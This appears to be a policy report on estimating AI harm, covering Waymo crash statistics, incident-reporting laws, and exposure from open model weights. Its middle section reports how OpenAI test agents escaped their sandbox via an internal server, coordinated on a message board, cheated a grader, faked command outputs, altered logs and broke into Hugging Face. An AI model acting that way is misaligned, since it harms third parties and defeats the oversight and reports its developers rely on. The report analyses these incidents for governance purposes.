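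RAND's rate gives three expected deaths where the institute's gives six expected fatal crashes, because RAND counts deaths and the institute counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. If two cars collide and one person dies, RAND counts one death, but the institute counts both cars. Waymo's crashes require the institute's method, since the company records every crash its cars are in.

The RAND calculation also assumes that the same driver covers the whole distance, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The company has driven about four fifths of its miles since the start of 2025, averaging nearly 3 million a week. At that pace, if a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have a good chance of detecting the change within five or six weeks. Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious-injury crashes would take about six years. A monitoring body therefore has to watch the frequent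 minor crashes and assume that the rare serious ones rise and fall with them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison and the institute's both exclude freeways, so neither measures how safely the cars drive there. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

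Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, and on 19 November it filed two recalls. Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which the cars had entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo is still working on a remedy and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this recall on 6 November.

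None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. The crash-reporting order does not cover near misses like these, so they would not have changed the 82% even if the comparison had included freeways. No one has published a count of the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the cars fail to handle them. The department had to judge how bad a crash might be if a car reached a road crew at freeway speed.

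That judgement is easier to defend because an earlier remedy had failed. Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 of its cars in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Similarly, Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after the company said it had fixed the problem, and NHTSA is investigating why.

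The average also does not show how the risk is distributed. A person who misreads a road closure affects one car, but Waymo's cars share software, so thousands of them can have the same fault at once. A small change in the road environment or the code could therefore cause many crashes in a short time, which a rate calculated over several years would not predict.

### Why the same method fails for general-purpose models

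Waymo's past crash rates are a reasonable guide to future ones because its cars do one job, and a mile on a Phoenix street this year is much like a mile there last year. The freeway incidents illustrate how even a slight change in the job can quickly make past rates a poor guide. Users and developers regularly give a general-purpose model new jobs, and a low rate of harm in homework help is weak evidence about the rate in medical advice.

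Exposure and harm are also much easier to measure for cars than for chatbots. A car records its mileage, but the number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure to a chatbot because one conversation may be trivial and the next may concern suicide. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report within minutes, while harm from a chatbot's bad advice may never be traced to that advice.

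Waymo's comparison assumes that every mile its cars drive replaces one that a person would have driven. However, some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between rides. Since Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of its human baseline, its service reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. With the less favourable 70% reduction, the share has to exceed 30%. A comparable break-even point cannot be calculated for chatbots, because there are no public records of how often people make the same mistakes without one.

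A monitoring body could still use the method where an organisation gives a general-purpose model one narrow job. For example, a hospital that used a model only to sort emergency calls could count the calls, follow up the patients and compare their outcomes with those of callers assessed by nurses.

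## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and the laws on incident reporting

Driverless-car companies must report a serious crash to the American road-safety regulator within five days. Developers of general-purpose models have had similar duties for little more than a year, and the laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that the best-known AI accident of 2026 may not have qualified under any of them. It happened in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a many-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Outsiders know a good deal about the breach, mainly because the two companies chose to publish accounts of it.

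### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most its models could do, the company had turned off the safeguards that stop the public versions from hacking. It intended each agent to work alone, on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software. They left messages for one another on the server and used it to reach the internet, where some of them searched for the test's answers and got into Hugging Face's systems.

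Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating. Some had read that the test also checks how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this.

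| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, and the agents start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
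| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public models. It did not know whose agents they were. The entry in the OECD's news-based monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), does not name a developer either.

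In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. According to the company's later timeline, the alert came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days after the agents first ran code there. The managers who handled the server crash in early July had not understood the significance of what another team had seen in May.

OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike on the technical investigation and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that three researchers spent six days on the study and produced a 91-page report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But nearly all their data came from one week in July, and their agreement with the company covered only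 what the agents did and why. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems and how well OpenAI investigated the incident. The researchers therefore could not examine why nobody acted on the warning in May, which a regulator would probably want to know.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' live systems. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox.

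### Why California did not require a report

Researchers including Gailmard, Spence and Ho have proposed that AI regulators copy medicine's system for reporting side effects, known as adverse-event reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites their work for the point that such reports can uncover new risks. A group of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also recommended adverse-event reporting for AI in 2025. That July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding the group's ideas to a bill that became SB 53.

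Legislators weakened the bill before it passed by making some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually cause harm and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

The law now requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three kinds:

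- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes a further kind of incident that requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

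At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the kinds of incident that require harm, since the breach injured nobody and neither company has described damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Greenblatt reports that agents faked the output of their own commands in more than 7% of the transcripts and altered some activity logs. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exemption for tests might not apply. However, the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scoring program and only rarely to deceive people, and it is debatable whether any of this raised catastrophic risk. Snow gave the state's view more than two weeks before the researchers published this evidence.

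OpenAI could easily have met the reporting deadline. McGuireWoods (2025), also a law firm, says the deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the intrusion. The breach stayed out of the state's records because of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. California's attorney general has separately opened an investigation, so a company can face official questions about an incident it had no duty to report.

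### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but, as Fischer and Presta point out, keeps essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. So does an Illinois law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. OpenAI would have met the shorter deadline too, but these laws probably still would not have required it to report anything. No American federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes.

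The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report incidents. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and the reports go to national regulators. The usual deadline is 15 days, with 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 has little bearing on an experimental model inside a laboratory.

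OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the breach. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which complicates the question because OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the hacking.

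The AI Office has more power to follow up than the Californian agency. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the office has had its enforcement powers only since August. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These topics include some of what OpenAI had kept out of the METR and Redwood investigation.

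### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. The table below compares these laws on those seven choices. Some entries, especially in the first row, are matters of judgement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
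|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal: learning or accountability** | Mostly accountability | Mostly accountability | Mostly accountability | Mostly accountability |
| **Who reports, and to whom** | Developers, and any member of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services | Developers, to a new agency called DIGIT | Developers of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators |
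| **Type of incident** | Safety, and some security | Much the same | Safety and rights; security under non-binding guidance | Safety and rights |
| **How far the risk has gone** | Actual harm, except for deception | Much the same | Actual harm | Actual harm |
| **Voluntary or mandatory** | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Anonymity** | State knows the developer; public summaries do not name it | Agency knows the developer | AI Office knows the developer | Regulator knows the provider |
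| **What happens next** | Possible sharing with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government; yearly summaries from 2027 | DIGIT monitors incidents and enforces the law | Requests for information, corrective measures, possible fines | Provider investigates; regulator can order corrections |

The laws differ most in who receives the report, but the fourth row of the table was decisive for Hugging Face. All four duties focus on events that have already done serious harm. They don't cover a near miss unless it involves deception, nor do they cover a break-in that an agent abandons after finding nothing useful.

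Wei and Heim warn that learning and accountability often conflict, so few reporting systems try to do both. A company that expects a fine will write as little as it can, and California requires very little. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, the state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer could comply with a single paragraph that doesn't explain why its agents had started sharing messages.

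### What GovAI would change

The Centre for the Governance of AI used the breach as its main example in a policy brief in September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
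4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the biggest difference. If the unauthorised internet access in late May had counted as a near miss, a report with a 15-day deadline would have been due by the middle of June, almost four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's own managers missed the significance of the same facts. But writing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to explain what the agents were doing, and an official could have asked whether they had stopped.

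A near-miss rule needs a limit, though. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. If each attempt counted as a near miss, a regulator could receive thousands of reports from one run. A narrower rule might cover only cases where an agent gets past a barrier and reaches a system that its developer meant to keep closed.

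The fourth and fifth recommendations matter mainly for investigators. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and if the developer had been less forthcoming, the victim might never have learned who was responsible. Record-keeping rules would also have to ensure that agents can't access the records. The agents tried to rewrite transcripts of their own activity, but in the data that METR and Redwood saw, they never edited the original copies.

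METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to find what drove the model's behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is close to GovAI's third recommendation. The EU has no such requirement, even for incidents that companies must report.

### Compulsory or voluntary, confidential or public

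The best argument for voluntary reporting is how much OpenAI published. It gave outsiders transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and it described its own mistakes in more detail than any American law requires. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the details of how they use the agreement are unclear (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

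But OpenAI disclosed its part after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to the police. In the Medicare and Gemini cases, the companies took much longer. Voluntary reporting is weakest when a company knows about an incident and the victim doesn't, which is also when a report would be most useful.

Most researchers want both mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a mixed system two years before the breach. Aviation has one, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration runs for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. For AI, the law could require a short report soon after an incident and leave the fuller account to a voluntary channel whose staff have no power to punish.

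There are practical reasons to keep incident reports secret. A detailed report can describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies write more frankly when competitors and lawyers won't read the result. California therefore publishes only anonymous, combined information once a year. There are so few advanced developers and qualifying incidents that this summary may contain almost nothing. If it included an attack by agents on a large AI platform, readers would guess the company at once. A better approach would be for the agency to keep each report confidential until the companies had fixed the flaws, then publish the causes.

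### Catastrophes only, or ordinary agents too

California's Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. An agency with a small staff can read a few serious reports properly, but not thousands of trivial ones. The US road-safety regulator has cut back its own crash-reporting rules to reduce companies' paperwork.

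Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law doesn't cover a growing share of the danger because it identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A smaller model can be just as risky if someone gives it tools and lets it act without supervision. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026, in which open-weight models, which anyone can download, powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it couldn't report the worm. They recommend basing the duty to report on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and collecting reports from companies throughout the supply chain.

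This would catch more, but the agency would then have to deal with hospitals, banks and small software firms, many of which wouldn't know whether a model had caused a failure. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that there are no standards yet for what an AI incident is or how to analyse one. Pesticide reporting, which Wei and Heim use as their example of wide coverage, relies on doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies. A monitoring body can't create a network like that in a year or two, but it could start with the large developers and the companies that host agents, because they already keep logs.

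The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed federal law, also has a gap that would apparently have excluded this breach. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test. Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but the draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

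### Protection for companies that report

A company that admits its agents broke into another firm gives evidence against itself. GovAI therefore wants to test safe harbours, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Matias and Zhang also worry that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

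Critics can reply that developers hardly need more protection. Fischer and Presta note that the main American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. In most cases so far, the companies have not been held legally responsible. A broad safe harbour could also leave the victim to pay for the repairs.

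The effect of a safe harbour depends on what the law protects. The law could bar a regulator from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the victim free to sue over the break-in and prove the facts from its own logs. It could also limit the protection to companies that report on time and keep their records, so that a company that waited two months to report would lose it. Neither GovAI nor IAPS has evidence from the AI industry that safe harbours produce more candid reports, which is a good reason for a pilot.

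### Causes, a minimum count and a missing denominator

For someone estimating expected harm, the most useful part of an incident report is the explanation of what went wrong. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

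(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This identifies a condition that greatly raises the probability of a break-in, though it doesn't give the probability itself. In response, developers can remove impossible tasks or let agents give up, and evaluators can look for the same behaviour in other models.

Reports also set a minimum for the number of incidents. By autumn 2026, there had been at least one serious break-in from OpenAI's tests and several more from its rivals' models, so any estimate that puts the yearly number near zero is wrong. The true number is probably higher than the reported one, since OpenAI's review also found a few accounts on other services that its agents had used without permission.

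Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The probability that an incident would be reported rose because companies had started looking. The cluster of reports therefore doesn't establish that agents suddenly became more dangerous in the summer of 2026.

Two independent sources of reports would help to estimate how many cases are missing. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins and victims report 20, with 10 on both lists. The developers have reported half of the victims' cases, so their 40 may be about half of a total of 80, of which 50 are known. If developers search harder once a victim has complained, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. Even a rough figure would be an improvement. Long-running reporting systems can capture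 a much larger share of cases. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American aviation authority's reporting systems.

Estimating a rate of harm would still require the number of opportunities for harm. The 700 agents that joined the attack can't be counted as 700 independent opportunities, because they shared what they found through the message board, which makes them statistically much closer to one event. OpenAI also hasn't published how many comparable test runs ended without an escape. It evidently has data of this kind, since it plotted how often agents communicated without permission over the course of a training run. None of the laws requires developers to include such figures in an incident report, although the number of similar runs in the previous year would add one line to the form.

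## Open model weights and the question of who has access

A law can require a developer to report how often it ran a model, because the developer has the records. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, other people run the model on their own machines, and nobody has the total. A monitoring body can still collect data on who has access. These data put an upper limit on how many people could misuse the model, though they don't show how many do. A government can also change access more easily than people's intentions.

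### Too little evidence to restrict, or to rule it out

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study powerful models with public weights. NTIA received 332 comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later.

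The report counted only marginal risks and benefits, which it defined strictly. A risk from open weights had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater than the risk from similar models that people can use only through a company's interface.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future open models would add it to the risk from the open models already released.

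The third condition exists because no restriction can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also makes the evidence very hard to collect in time, because it concerns the next model to be released and researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk serious enough to justify stopping a release might arrive only after that release.

The same report lists many benefits of open weights. Small companies, universities and charities can build on a model that they could never afford to train. Organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, can run it without sending the data to anyone. Safety researchers can study how it works inside, and communities too small to interest a large company can adapt it to their needs. Open weights also reduce a few developers' control of the market, and a greater variety of models makes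 it less likely that one model's faults will affect everybody. NTIA qualified some of these points, noting that researchers still need computing power and training data, and that an open model could become so popular that everyone depends on it. The agency did not try to measure the benefits and risks in a common unit.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

NTIA proposed a permanent programme instead of a restriction. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. For each risk, they would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. Some indicators are technical, such as how well AI agents can manipulate things outside the computer, and others are social, such as how widely people have adopted a system.

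The most useful indicator for open weights is the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. During that time, officials can study the closed model and prepare for the open one. NTIA also warned against relying on size to decide which models to monitor. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the company's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many parameters.

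An appendix works through an example in which AI might help one person build a weapon. The first indicator is the education that person would need, from a doctorate down to no particular qualification. The second is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Together they form a grid of 16 cells, each listing possible responses. If somebody with a master's degree could build the weapon using materials from an unrestricted specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If building it takes a doctorate and the supplier records each purchase, the government does nothing.

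The grid shows that officials can sometimes reduce a risk from AI by regulating something else. But it doesn't include how many people have the model, how many would try to build a weapon or how many would die, so no one can estimate expected harm from it. NTIA offered it only as an illustration of the process.

### What became of the programme

The government does not appear to have set up the programme. NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report.

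In August 2026, the Trump administration completed guidelines under which developers voluntarily submit some models for government testing before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the guidelines cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempt American open-weight models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for these reviews.

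This is closer to NTIA's advice than it looks. NTIA also wanted the government to test leading closed models, because open models tend to match them later. While that holds, tests of closed models give early warning about open ones. But a warning helps only if officials have already decided how to respond to it, and the exemption leaves that undecided for open weights.

### Access as a multiplier of harm

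Anterola and colleagues turn access into a number. They take the expected harm from a model that anyone can use through a public interface and multiply it by an exposure scalar, s:

harm under a release condition = s × harm with public access

By one estimate, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To estimate the harm under other levels of access, this figure is multiplied by a scalar. The scalar is 1 for public access by definition, and it can exceed 1 for open weights because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

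| Release condition | Scalar, least skilled attackers | Scalar, most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01bn |

The scalar has five components, which differ between kinds of attacker:

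s = access × capability × throughput × missed detection + leakage

Access is the share of harmful users who get in, and capability is the share of the model's help they still get after refusals. Throughput is how much they can use the model, and missed detection is the share of misuse the company misses. Leakage covers ways around these controls, such as theft of the weights. Suppose a vetting scheme admits 10% of harmful users, they get 90% of the model's help at half the usual volume, and the company misses 20% of misuse. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.9%. If leakage adds another 0.5%, total exposure is 1.4% of the public level.

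That would be just low enough for the benchmark of $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use. The highest acceptable scalar is the benchmark divided by the harm with public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

$500 million ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.74%

In the invented example, doubling the leakage would raise exposure to 1.9% and the added harm to about $1.3 billion.

These percentages weight each harmful user by the damage that user would do. A scheme could turn away 99% of criminals and still fail if the other 1% included the most capable ones. In the table's estimates, break-ins at large firms account for about half of the remaining harm when only vetted users have access, compared with about a quarter of the harm when access is public.

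### How much the scalars can bear

The table's figure for vetted users corresponds to an average exposure of about 0.47%, which meets both benchmarks. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that every scalar is their own guess. If vetted access were a little over three times as porous as they assume, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing scheme meets it.

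Some of the guesses are odd. In the row for safety filters, the assumed reduction in risk is larger for highly skilled attackers than for beginners, though skilled attackers are probably better at getting around filters.

Applying the same doubling for open weights to every attacker is also doubtful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and altering the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which favours well-resourced attackers. But it also explains that beginners may not be far behind, because one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else.

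The figures also imply that a model that never completes the test attack on a simulated company network would add $49.9 billion a year to cybercrime costs with public access, and almost $100 billion with open weights. Open models at that level have been available for some time, so the larger increase should already have occurred. The baseline estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime costs is too uncertain to show whether it has.

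### Checking a vetting scheme

An auditor could measure most of the components. Anterola and colleagues list the data this would require:

- how often identity checks accept someone they should reject, including people who fool a camera with a photograph or a mask;
- how often users get around refusals and monitoring;
- how often criminals take over a legitimate customer's account;
- how well the company protects the weights from theft;
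- how easily a banned user can buy access through a front company or another intermediary.

Companies publish few of these figures. The available data is scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and there may be no public data for some combinations of attacker and release condition. No public body can currently compel companies to provide the figures for a shared threshold. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, even if that framework is weaker than a competitor's.

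A public body could test the first item fairly cheaply by sending in fake applicants with the kinds of false identity that criminals use. A company that relied on identity checks alone would have to reject about 200 such applicants in a row to show with 95% confidence that it had met the 1.5% target, and about 400 for the 0.74% target. The result would apply only to false identities no better than the testers' own, and a foreign intelligence service could probably produce better ones. Anterola and colleagues assume that nearly all state-backed attackers could pass as legitimate users, which is why their scalar for vetted access is 90 times as high for the most skilled group as for the least skilled.

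Vetting schemes also produce useful records. OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme alongside GPT-5.5, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it approves. Each company must know how many applicants it has accepted and rejected, and how many accounts it later suspended. A monitoring body could ask for those totals without seeing any conversations, and use them to count the people with access. That count is a better starting point for estimating exposure than the number of people who own a computer.

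### What disappears when the weights are public

When a model's weights are open, a monitoring body loses most of the information it needs. OpenAI has its users' conversations, so it could estimate what share of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. Nobody can produce that figure for people who talk to a downloaded model. The developer can't see how many people use it, for what, or how often it harms them. Incidents are also harder to trace, because the person who discovers a scam or a break-in may be unable to tell which model the criminal used.

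The developer of an open model also can't recall it. Waymo can update the software in its whole fleet, but the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Removing the weights from a site such as Hugging Face doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

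Finally, people alter the model, so test results for the original may not apply to the altered copies. They can deliberately weaken its safeguards with little training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Further training on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safeguards unintentionally.

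Before a developer releases a model's weights, evaluators can train a copy to be as dangerous as possible, measure what it can do, and compare it with models that people can already get. This estimates the model's maximum ability to cause harm better than testing the original does, though a later attacker may have better methods. It doesn't measure how many people will use that ability.

### What remains visible

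Download counts from distribution sites are a poor measure of exposure. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated system may download the same file every day. The counts also exclude copies shared elsewhere. Downloads are therefore better for comparing the popularity of models than for estimating use. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, for instance, finds that the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen dominate worldwide adoption of open weights.

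Researchers can also trace derivative models, which are altered versions that people publish under a new name. The newsletter consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts six national AI projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Such counts help show how far a fault in the original model could spread. But they include only derivatives that people publish and label, and criminals have little reason to do either. Researchers have methods for recognising a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour, but people can defeat them with some effort.

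Companies that host open models and rent out computing power can see more of who uses them. The NTIA points out that people tend to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where the operator can at least identify the customer. Abuse of similar closed models also gives indirect evidence of how open models are misused, since criminals probably want much the same things from both.

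The indicator with the best current figures is how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

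Older estimates were longer but varied widely. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, includes comments from the Center for AI Policy, which estimated about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI, which estimated six to twelve. Meta thought that no general estimate was possible because the time depends on variables such as the business models of the companies deploying the models. Hugging Face said that it varies with a model's usefulness and cost.

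The gap between open and closed models can be wide on particular tasks. When the British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If closed models improve twice as fast, open models that stay five months behind are twice as far behind in ability.

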